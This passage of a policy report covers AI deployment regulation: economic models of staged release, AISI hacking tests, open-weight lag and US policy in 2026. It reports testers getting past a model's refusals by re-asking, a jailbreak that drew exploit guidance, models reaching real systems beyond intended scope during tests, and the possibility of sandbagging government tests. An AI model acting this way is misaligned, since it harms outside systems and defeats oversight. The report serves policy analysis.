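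In the worked example, if deployment is irreversible and a share *x* of the economy adopts in the first period, Gans's assumption gives a total value of 0.3 + 0.9*x* − 0.6*x*². This value peaks at about 0.64, when three-quarters of the economy adopts. If one-tenth adopts, the value is 0.38, less than half of what the same trial was worth when it was sure to reveal the truth.

Gans compares these choices with what a planner would do if learning were impossible. The possibility of learning makes an optimist, for whom deployment is worthwhile on current knowledge, more cautious. In this example, the optimist's best first-period share falls from 1 to 0.75. A pessimist may become bolder. If the probability of danger is 0.15, deployment loses 0.05 per period on average, and a pessimist who could not learn would never deploy. With learning, adoption in about 47 per cent of the economy is worth 0.15,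 because wider adoption would be justified if no bad news arrived. If deployment is reversible, the prospect of learning from use favours faster adoption for optimists and for pessimists who are not too pessimistic.

Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and thinks it is often cheaper, but expects it to miss some harms. A laboratory can test what a product does to one user, but not easily how students behave once all their classmates have the product, or how a new social media algorithm changes public debate. The borrowed down-payments that weakened China's mortgage rules were a harm of this kind.

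The assumption that detection rises in exact proportion to adoption is hard to defend in general, because small trials quickly reveal common problems but can miss harms that are rare or appear only at scale. Gans's model therefore supports fewer conclusions about any particular AI system than it seems to, but it does make clear that an advocate of rapid deployment has to show both that wide use will reveal the harm and that people can then do something about it.

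### Testing before approval

Developers and regulators may disagree about the risks before any learning takes place. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a single developer who is more optimistic than the rest of society and bears little or none of the harm to other people. The developer can release an AI system to everyone or first give it to a limited number of users, which they call beta testing. In this model, the first users reveal the most about the risks. For example, if testing the system with everyone were certain to reveal the risks, testing it with a tenth of them might have about a 32 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 10 per cent in Gans's model.

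The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the damage. Making developers pay after damage happens works if they judge the risk correctly, but a developer who is sure the system is harmless expects to pay nothing, so the tax changes nothing. A regulator could instead charge in advance for the expected damage and adjust the charge for each developer's optimism, but it can't see what developers believe, and if asked, they have a reason to exaggerate their worries to lower the charge. Limited liability makes payment after the damage an even weaker deterrent, because a company can't pay for damage far beyond what it owns.

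Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy controls how many people can use an AI system. If the uncertainty is small, the regulator allows full release. If it is large, the regulator caps the number of users in a beta test, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal depending on the results. This works even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. In an earlier version of the paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) found that regulatory approval alone was not enough, and favoured mandatory testing together with liability when tests are cheap. The difference between the two versions shows how much the best policy depends on how economists model the problem.

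The 2026 model mostly assumes that a release can be undone. For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues set the weight of the second period to zero. The regulator then decides without testing, allowing any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbidding the rest. This seems too pessimistic about trials, because it rules out expanding a small irreversible release after good results. The option to expand is what made the one-tenth trial valuable in the worked example.

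### Hard quotas and weak optimism

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a firm that learns in private as it develops an irreversible technology. The regulator doesn't know how quickly the firm will learn, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for a robust policy, meaning one that gives the best result when the firm's learning process is the worst possible for society.

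The answer is a fixed tax with a hard quota. The firm pays a single fee to take part and may then develop the technology up to a set level but no further. Both the quota and the fee depend only on what people believed at the start. The quota is the level that would give the firm and society the greatest combined benefit if nobody learned anything more, and the fee is the firm's expected gain from reaching it.

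If the regulator charges nothing extra below the quota, the firm can respond freely to what it learns. By assumption, the firm always wants at least as much development as society does. If the firm decides to stop after bad news, society would want to stop too, so the regulator has no reason to interfere. A tax that rose with each step might make the firm stop when continuing would be better for everyone.

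The quota deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when the firm is optimistic enough to continue but society, with the same information, would stop. Suppose society loses 6 if a technology is dangerous but the firm loses only 2, and each gains 1 if it is safe. The firm will continue while the probability of danger is below one-third, but society should stop above one-seventh. Between about 14 and 33 per cent, a firm that judges the risk honestly will continue even though the expected effect on society is harmful.

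If the main danger is a rare disaster, each month without an accident makes a developer slightly more optimistic, perhaps just enough to continue development. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard quota, for instance under a simple tax on each unit of development, the worst case can be unboundedly bad for society. A developer's clean safety record is therefore a poor reason to remove a limit if the feared harm would come all at once.

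A hard quota also stops a firm that has learned the technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this drawback because, in the worst case, the regulator can't tell well-founded confidence from weak optimism. When the regulator also learns, the best policy is an adaptive quota that rises or falls with the regulator's own assessment, regardless of the firm's optimism. A regulator that never learns can only keep the original quota or guess, so regulators need their own experts.

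### Technology speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale a technology, and it can never scale it back. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal information. The two can also interact, since a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for several years. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either bears too little of the harm or takes too much of the gain.

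The best guaranteed policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology can grow in each period. The regulator sets the limit at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, and revises the limit as it learns. The company may go more slowly, and pays nothing as long as it stays within the limit. In the worked example, the limit would be one-tenth in the first period. In the second, it would rise to full scale if the trial showed the technology was safe, and stay at one-tenth if not.

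If the company knows no more than the regulator, no policy can beat direct control by the regulator, so direct control sets an upper bound on what any policy can guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit never does worse than direct control, whatever the company knows. If a company goes slower than the limit, it has seen bad news or wants to wait for more information. Since it has less reason for caution than society, its caution benefits society too.

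The second result concerns time consistency. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator would still be willing to follow it at every later point, whatever has happened by then. This means that no other policy from that point on would do at least as well however the company learns and whatever its goals, and better in some cases. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy that is time-consistent.

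Other robust policies fail this test because the regulator would later want to change them. For example, a charge that falls as a company scales up rewards the company for continuing to scale. Once the company has partly scaled up, the regulator would prefer to flatten the charge so that the company stops sooner when it has doubts. A company that expected this would change its behaviour in advance. A speed limit passes the test because it never requires the regulator to make a promise it will later regret.

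This property is useful for any rule that has to survive a crisis, but the regulator in the model never changes its goals, faces no lobbying and loses no lawsuits. When the FDA postponed its review of e-cigarettes, the industry gained time to work on new legislation. A speed limit could fail in the same way, because a company may be able to persuade politicians to repeal a rule that a faithful regulator would always want to keep.

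Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow growth also buys time to reduce the harm, through safety research or new institutions. This strengthens the case for a limit if, as they assume, harm is harder to fix at larger scale. They don't recommend any particular limit for AI. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models looks premature in hindsight, because people have learned a great deal from stronger systems without significant harm. That judgement deserves some caution, because a bad decision can still turn out well. In the worked example, nine out of ten people who deploy an irreversible technology too early will never regret it.

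### Whether the assumptions fit AI

All these models describe a technology by a single level or share. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggested in 2024 that for AI this might be the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is fairly easy to define but an imperfect guide to danger. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, a cap that doubles every year allows effective computation to quadruple every year. Another possible measure is the number of users, which can move in the opposite direction from training computation when a company gives a very capable model to only a few customers. Fraud probably depends more on the number of users, and help with weapons more on the model's abilities. A regulator would need several limits, and the models don't include a way to combine them.

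The cap also works only if companies obey it. In the formal models, the penalty for exceeding it is infinite, but real penalties are finite and companies may escape them. Suppose a company expects to gain $100 million by exceeding a limit and has a one in ten chance of getting caught. Only a fine above $1 billion would deter it, and a small company could not pay that. China's ban on guaranteed loans was clear, yet many lending platforms ignored it for almost two years. A limit on training the largest models might be easier to enforce, because few companies can afford the necessary computers, but a regulator would need to know where those computers are and what the companies are doing with them.

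The models assume one regulator, but AI has many. Guerreiro and colleagues point to separate work by Lian and Schaab on how competition between countries shapes AI regulation. A variation on the worked example shows the basic difficulty. Two equal countries face the irreversible version, and waiting reveals the truth. The loss of 6 is now a benefit of 1 minus damage of 7, and deployment by either country causes half of that damage in each country.

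| | Other country waits | Other country deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **This country waits** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **This country deploys** | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Each country does better by deploying, whatever the other does. Both therefore deploy and get 0.6, although each would have got 0.9 if both had waited. A country that waits alone gives up the early benefits and still suffers half the damage. A national speed limit can still make sense if most of the harm stays at home, if the country is well ahead of its rivals, or if others are likely to copy it. Otherwise the limit needs an agreement between countries and some way of checking that the other side keeps to it.

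The last assumption, that harm grows with scale, is the most serious for AI, and all of these models share it. Acemoglu and Lensman add up damage across the sectors that use the technology, Guerreiro and colleagues make harm to others proportional to the number of users, and both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's models limit harm by limiting the level of technology. A small enough first step therefore does little damage in these models. That is reasonable for misleading advice or lost jobs, but wrong for a system that could help one person start a pandemic, or for an open-weight model, whose few published copies can become millions.

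If harm doesn't shrink with scale, the one-tenth trial in the worked example is worth −0.21, because it exposes society to the full danger in exchange for a tenth of the first period's benefit. Full deployment is better, at 0.6. If the loss were 12 instead of 6, full deployment would lose 0.3 per period on average and the trial would lose 1.41 in total. The best choice would then be never to release the technology, unless someone could find out whether it is harmful without releasing it.

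If someone could, waiting would still be worth 0.9, whether the loss was 6 or 12. Testing before release is therefore worth 0.3 more than the best alternative when the loss is 6, and 0.9 more when it is 12. Gans's warning that laboratories miss the effects of wide use matters less for this kind of harm. If one capable user is enough to cause a disaster, testers can look directly for the dangerous ability instead of waiting to see how millions of people behave.

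## How fast AI dangers appear and whether they can be undone

Testing an AI system before release helps only if testers find a dangerous ability before other people can use it. The time they have depends on how quickly AI systems improve and how quickly an ability spreads. How serious it is to miss one depends on whether anyone can repair the damage.

### Sorting harms by speed and reversibility

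The table sorts AI harms by how fast they spread and whether switching off the system ends them.

| Harm | How fast it spreads | Does switching off the system end it? | What else can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty product on the developer's own computers | Within hours, if every customer gets the same update | Yes, apart from damage already done | Compensation |
| Dangerous open-weight model | Copies within days, misuse over months | No | Stronger defences against misuse |
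| Disclosed method of attack | As fast as people can learn and use it | No | Repairing or replacing the target |
| Loss of control over a system | Possibly as fast as the system can act | Only if the operator can still switch it off | Isolating the system beforehand |

A faulty product can spread the fastest and still be the easiest to deal with. If an update makes a medical chatbot recommend wrong doses, every user may get bad advice that day, but the company can restore the old version the same evening.

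In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban some of them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. AISI says this creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because anyone with the weights can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

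A method of attack is information, so shutting down the AI that discovered it does not remove the danger. The danger lasts until people fix the software or replace the code that the method breaks.

Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits its operators set and they may be unable to stop it. A mild example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. These incidents appear to be much less serious than a system copying itself to computers its operator can't reach.

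A harm can also move from one row of the table to another. A thief who steals a closed model's weights can publish them, making it an open-weight model, and someone may already have learned a method of attack from a chatbot by the time the company switches it off. A regulator therefore can't tell from the product alone whether its harms can be undone.

### The AI Security Institute's network tests

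The most detailed public measurements of how fast AI dangers appear concern hacking. AISI tests whether models can take over simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to control all of it. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

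In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the range was easier than a real target because it had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

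AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It follows many of the practices that security experts recommend and contains no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

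Zero Energy still had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not show what the public versions would do. But testing without safeguards is right for a model that someone might steal or publish, because anyone with the weights can remove them.

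Models jumped from no successes to complete success without a gradual warning, so a regulator that planned to act when they took over the network in one run out of five would never have seen that result. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI took almost as long to build Zero Energy as OpenAI's competitors have recently taken to publish open-weight models with older hacking abilities.

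### Measuring how fast ability doubles

Cyber ranges give occasional results, so AISI also estimates a trend. It gives models smaller hacking tasks and records how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the newer figure with a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, which AISI calculated from data published by METR, a research non-profit. Lyptus Research tested models on hacking with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities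 are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The agreement is encouraging, but the groups use similar methods and could share the same errors. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what a model can do with a higher limit. Leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on a single release.

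Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat the trend by a wide margin. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI's tasks could no longer measure them properly. The 4.7-month doubling time may therefore be out of date, and AISI didn't know whether these two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

### The arithmetic of delay

If something doubles every *d* months and regulators take *R* months to respond, it grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*) in that time. Annual peer-to-peer lending in China doubled about every 8.4 months between 2013 and 2016, so it grew by a factor of 2^(32/8.4), or about 14, in the 32 months from the end of 2013 to the detailed rules of August 2016. The table applies the same delay, and two shorter ones, to the published estimates for AI.

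| What doubles | Doubling time (months) | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese peer-to-peer lending, 2013–2016 | 8.4 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 14 times |
| Hacking horizon, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 16 times |
| Hacking horizon, Lyptus Research | 5.7 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 49 times |
| Hacking horizon, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 112 times |
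| Software horizon, from METR's data | 4.2 | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 197 times |

A long delay also makes the future much harder to predict. The highest and lowest estimates for AI differ by less than a factor of two after six months, but by a factor of 12 after 32 months. A government that can respond within months therefore relies less on an accurate forecast.

By the same formula, a government that wants to keep growth below a factor of *k* must respond within *d* × log₂*k* months. For a tenfold limit, that is about 28 months at the speed of Chinese lending and 16 months at AISI's newer estimate. Britain's financial regulator took three years to turn its warning about lending platforms into binding rules.

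These numbers measure task length, and a model that can do 30 hours of expert work does not necessarily cause 112 times as much harm as one that can do 16 minutes. Harm might grow more slowly because attackers take time to start using the new ability. Or it might barely change for years and then rise suddenly once models can complete a whole attack without help.

### How long closed models stay ahead

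For open-weight models, the time available to respond to a dangerous ability is roughly the time between a closed model first showing it and an open one matching it. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on cyber ranges. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

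Other measurements of the lag differ, partly because they compare different skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, for the research organisation Epoch AI) estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in cyber skills. For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December 2026. It was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

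A model that is slightly behind in general ability can be further behind in hacking. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. It scored 32.2 per cent on hacking in an assessment by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, while leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The assessment is preliminary (NIST (2026), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*), and the difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months, since scores can climb quickly.

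If AISI's gap of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model could match the public GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, between March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming this, because its comparison covers models from before the big improvements of April 2026, and open-weight developers may not repeat those improvements. All of these measurements count from a closed model's release, and its developer may have had the ability in private for months beforehand.

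Price is unlikely to slow the spread. A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress.

### Software flaws found and fixed

AI also helps defenders find flaws in their own software, and the number of recorded flaws has grown very quickly. The security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new ones by mid-November (Clubic, 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). The volunteers and companies behind Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

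No public count matches every flaw recorded in 2026 with its repair, but one smaller record suggests that fixing is much slower than finding. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent had a recorded fix. The share will probably rise, because some reports were recent and maintainers may have repaired flaws without updating the ledger, but a fix protects only the people who install it.

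Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that VulnCheck found had hardly changed. But the total number of recorded flaws has more than doubled, so the number exploited has too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. These figures don't measure the number of attacks, since criminals may use one flaw against thousands of victims and another only once.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

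Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, shows how hard it is to handle a disclosed method of attack. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One badly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard, and the other improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The model did the HAWK research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them did little harm and warned designers away from a weak scheme.

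The cryptographer Matthew Green thought this was about the best time for AI to find weaknesses in codes, because the world is already replacing its older codes with post-quantum ones, designed to resist quantum computers, and AI can expose bad candidates before everyone depends on them. Willison (2026) quotes Green's reservation that this won't hold if AI breaks all of the hard mathematical problems that the codes rely on.

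In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies have brought forward their own move to those standards and will finish it in the first half of 2027.

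Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On 2 December, before the companies' joint statement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to switch faster. It had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), but the joint statement announced no pause.

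Keeping the methods secret gives people time to replace the weak codes. But it also means that most of them can't find out which of their systems are at risk, and outside researchers can't check the companies' assurance that the danger isn't immediate. The secret may not last long either, since two companies made discoveries of this kind separately and a third could do the same. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for disclosing discoveries carefully without slowing research, because nobody can assume that they will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

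Replacing a code may not undo all the harm. If a weakness affects encryption, anyone who recorded private messages years ago could read them once they learn how to exploit it, even if the sender has since switched to stronger encryption. Signatures are less exposed to this problem because a new scheme can stop future forgeries. The companies haven't said whether the weakness they found affects encryption or signatures.

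### Does growing ability mean growing harm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They see a growing gap between what AI achieves on tasks with checkable answers, such as hacking a test network, and on open-ended ones, such as running a criminal business. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

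For most of 2026, the evidence on attacks fitted this view quite well. Software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, but in September and again in early November Martin reported that experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review, judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want but would make them faster and more efficient.

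People who expect faster harm reply that attackers can copy an open-weight model in an afternoon and automate attacks, without the retraining, contracts and committees that slow down a hospital or a bank. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Unlike Chismon, some of these companies sell security products and so benefit from alarm.

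Slow organisations can also make things worse. If attackers adopt AI in weeks and their targets take a year to install fixes, the slow pace of human and organisational change holds back only the defenders. As an invented example, suppose each attacker's success doubles every six months and the number of attackers using AI doubles every 12 months. Harm then doubles every four months. If defenders also halve the share of attacks that get through every six months, harm doubles only every 12 months. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about resilience even if they are wrong about how long attackers take to adopt AI.

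On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The timing supports the critics, because strong open-weight models had appeared over the summer. But the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Ordinary precautions would therefore have stopped many of these attacks, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect.

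Better records could settle much of the disagreement, especially a monthly count of successful attacks and losses, collected the same way before and after each major open-weight release. If copying is all that attackers need, attacks should jump within weeks of a release, including attacks by people with little skill. If the speed depends on organisational change, attacks should rise gradually and come mostly from criminal groups that have had time to reorganise around the new tools. Insurance claims would help, because victims often hide attacks from the public but have to report them to insurers to be paid.

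Investigators could also record how long attackers take to use an ability after testers first see it, and compare losses at organisations that install repairs promptly with losses at similar ones that don't. If the prompt organisations stay safe while models improve, resilience works. If they begin to have losses too, as the Zero Energy results suggest they might, models have started to defeat good defences. Tests against networks with active defenders could show this before any losses occur.

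Such records would take time to collect, and waiting for them carries its own risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem an evidence dilemma, and it closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma. Waiting another year for better data on a faulty product may be reasonable, but data on an open-weight model that can take over a hardened network would arrive after copies of the model had spread.

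## The United States: from hands-off policy to pre-release review of AI models

Since January 2025, the US government has moved from removing AI rules to asking companies to show officials their most capable models before release. This is a current example of tolerate-then-tighten regulation, though an unusual one, because the government began to tighten before anyone had reported a disaster. Almost all of the new measures are voluntary, so it is hard to tell how much effect they have had.

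### Removing rules

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. Three days later he signed an order to remove other policies that he thought held the industry back. It gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, according to the legal site Counsel Stack. Another order, in December 2025, sought to override state AI laws, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

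In March 2026 the administration proposed a framework for national legislation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the framework's main topics, which include child protection, free speech and worker training, but not the dangerous abilities of frontier models.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which later became the first model to take over one of the British government's test networks. No law required Anthropic to restrict access, but it gave the model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

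The government reacted within weeks. In early May several other companies agreed to share models with officials for national security reasons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. By 21 May the White House had an order ready and invited leading AI executives to watch Trump sign it. Trump postponed the signing that day, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

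Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Mitchell calls it a scaled-back version, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published in May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies two notable changes from the draft. The first cut the maximum time the government could have with a new model from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry wanted 14. The second gave the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role.

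The full text is on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* page. It instructs agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

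1. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. It can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days are a maximum and come before the trusted partners get the model, although some news reports describe this as a 30-day review before public release. A developer can offer one day, or none, without breaking any rule.

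This arrangement is close to a tripwire, since it has a measurable condition and a named official to apply it. But nobody has to act when a model crosses the threshold. The law firm Linklaters warns that developers may not know where the threshold lies until the NSA decides, and the public may never learn that a model has crossed it. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify only if it were also good at hacking.

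### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a much stricter control under a different law. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic saw no practical way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone.

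The cause was apparently a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The law firm Steptoe reports that the jailbreak got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit a flaw. According to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

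The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used a confidential letter telling one company that it needed a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally count as exporting it, but only if the technology is released to that person. People who use Fable send questions and get answers without seeing the model's parameters or code. In 2016 Commerce itself wrote that potential access to a technology is not, on its own, a release.

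Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because export rules don't count giving foreigners the machine-readable version of a program as a release, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the original code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the restriction in court on 23 June.

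The Commerce Department lifted the restriction a week later, and Fable returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security problems itself, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. CAISI, the department's testing unit, tested Anthropic's new safety filter.

The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI offered the model only to a "small group of trusted partners", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. It released the model to the public on 9 July. By then officials were influencing when leading models came out and how many people could use them first.

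Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, thought this was expensive. He argues that developers have only a short time to earn high profits from a new model before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). He adds that nobody builds enormous data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". The best open-weight model was recently about 93 days behind the closed ones, so a 30-day delay could use up roughly a third of a developer's lead.

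### An unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on Saturday 1 August. On Monday an official told reporters that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day companies went to the White House to discuss it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the text they saw as a draft, so the framework may not have been quite finished.

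The White House decided to show the framework only to selected companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were also unhappy. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), which was still unpublished in mid-October.

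Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. There is less reason to keep the procedure secret, since publishing who reviews a model, how long they have and what happens if they find a problem would not help anyone cheat.

### The September accord

By September the government was under more pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked into other companies' systems, and congressional elections were due on 3 November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

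On 29 September Trump signed an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Its four voluntary steps included stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports. The companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking "in unintended ways". The June order leaves out this kind of hacking. The summer's incidents happened while companies were testing models, so a review before release would not necessarily have prevented them.

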